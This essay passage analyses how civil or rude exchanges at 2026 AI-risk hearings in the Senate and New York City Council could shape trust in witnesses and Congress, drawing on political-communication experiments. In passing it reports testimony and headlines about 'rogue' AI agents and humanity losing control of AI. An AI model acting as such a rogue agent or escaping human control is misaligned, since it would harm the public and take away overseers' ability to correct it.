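Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all said that AI development should slow down, and critics had called this a trick to get favourable regulation. Kokotajlo did not say whether the three men were sincere, but he made a prediction that people could check. He said that if the companies really slowed down, their progress towards automating research would visibly fall off, and everyone would know that the promise was genuine.

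Altman was absent, so viewers heard the criticism without a reply, as participants did in the experiment by Barnes and colleagues. Some may also have taken his absence to mean he had something to hide.

The senators disagreed mostly with one another. Liu reports that they split over whether slowing AI would give China the lead. Hawley wanted companies to pay for damage their AI causes, which put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He argued from a principle ("if you break it, you pay for it") rather than attacking anyone's character.

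Five days later, former insiders testified before the New York City Council. One was Jacob Coxon, whose resignation David Sacks had suggested was orchestrated. Gioino (2026), in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how large the risk was. A company that admits uncertainty may be more honest than one that gives a confident number, but it can look evasive beside witnesses who predict disaster.

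The roughest language that autumn came from outside the hearings. On 14 September, *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (Edelson, 2026) reported President Trump's attack on Amodei and other executives who wanted regulation, under a headline that quoted the words "a sick conspiracy". Hearings may be more civil because witnesses prepare their statements and a chairman controls the proceedings. But a few hearings cannot show what is typical, and senators have often been harsh to technology executives on other subjects.

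### What happens to a clip

Far more people may see a clip of a hearing than the hearing itself. In an invented example, 10,000 people watch a full two-hour hearing, and a million others see only a 20-second clip in which a senator calls a witness a fraud. The clip is less than 0.3% of the hearing, but it is all that 99% of the audience sees. If the witness answers with evidence a minute later, only the 10,000 who watched the full hearing hear it.

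Mutz and Reeves found that viewers thought the rude debate was more entertaining and were keener to watch the programme again, which is a reason to expect such clips to spread. A clip can also omit who was rude first. But vivid phrases can spread without any insult. Kokotajlo told the Senate that AI companies might think they had solved a safety problem when they had only "applied some duct tape that will fall off later". The same image came up at the New York hearing, and *Fortune* put it in a headline. A witness may therefore get as much coverage with a good comparison as with an insult.

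### How Congress talks and how popular it is

Frimer and Skitka found that Congress was more popular when its members spoke more civilly. But members may be ruder when they are fighting over something that people already dislike, so the finding does not prove that rudeness made Congress unpopular.

As evidence for that explanation, Mutz and Reeves cite Durr, Gilmour and Wolbrecht, who argued in 1997 that the public thinks less of Congress when it does its job of debating and settling controversial questions. If so, even a polite Congress would lose approval whenever it took up a divisive bill. The experiments by Mutz and Reeves suggest that tone also matters, since participants trusted Congress less after a rude debate than after a polite one with the same arguments.

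The medium may also matter. In a 2001 study by Carolyn Funk, people read about incivility among members of Congress, and their opinions shifted in the expected direction, but the shift was not statistically significant. Funk predicted a clearer effect on television. If she was right, a senator who berates an AI researcher on camera would harm the Senate's reputation more than one who makes the same attack in a written statement, though either effect could be brief.

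### Attacked, attacking or staying out

No experiment has tested these effects at an AI hearing, so any prediction for witnesses is an inference.

If a senator insults a little-known witness, the witness would probably lose some trust, as the scientists in the experiment by Egelhofer and colleagues did. A famous witness should lose less. An accusation about money is more dangerous than an insult, especially if the senator can point to a payment or shares. Viewers who dislike the senator's party may discount the charge and even sympathize with the witness. Unlike the scientists in the experiment, the witness can answer on the spot. A calm answer with evidence should work better than an insult in return.

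A witness who attacks someone risks losing more credibility than a scientist who does so on social media, because viewers probably expect more restraint under oath or before a committee. If he insults another witness who stays polite, viewers can also compare the two directly, which those who watched Bob and Neil could not do because both were rude. A factual criticism of a company's conduct, like Kokotajlo's, should damage a witness's credibility much less. He might gain some by admitting what the other side gets right.

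A third witness who stays out of the fight may benefit, as Vanni did when Landi attacked Baldi. She is better placed than most bystanders because a senator tired of the quarrel can ask her the next question. But a shouting match between two AI experts could lower trust in all AI experts if viewers generalise as they did from Bob and Neil to Congress.

### Viewers and legislators

These predictions concern people watching at home. Tone could matter less to legislators, who have staff who read the written testimony and can question an expert privately. Many legislators also know what they want before the hearing starts, and a senator who invited a witness to support a bill is unlikely to drop the bill because the witness was rude.

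Legislators may care how a witness looks to voters. If a clip makes an expert seem unhinged, a senator might stop inviting him even though she believes him. An insult could therefore affect policy by making a legislator fear embarrassment, without changing her views on AI.

The little evidence on legislators suggests that experts' warnings do not easily unite them. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that Congress still had no consensus on AI on 14 September 2026, after weeks of public alarm. At the Rogue AI hearing, senators heard the same witnesses and still disagreed about China. That disagreement is partly about strategy and values, so a more courteous witness would probably not have settled it.

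Researchers could test whether tone affects legislators by sending them or their staff summaries of the same testimony with and without an insult, and recording which witness they would ask to meet. Legislators might hide their real reactions if they knew about the test, and few would take part, so the test would have to be simple and probably begin with state legislators, who far outnumber senators.
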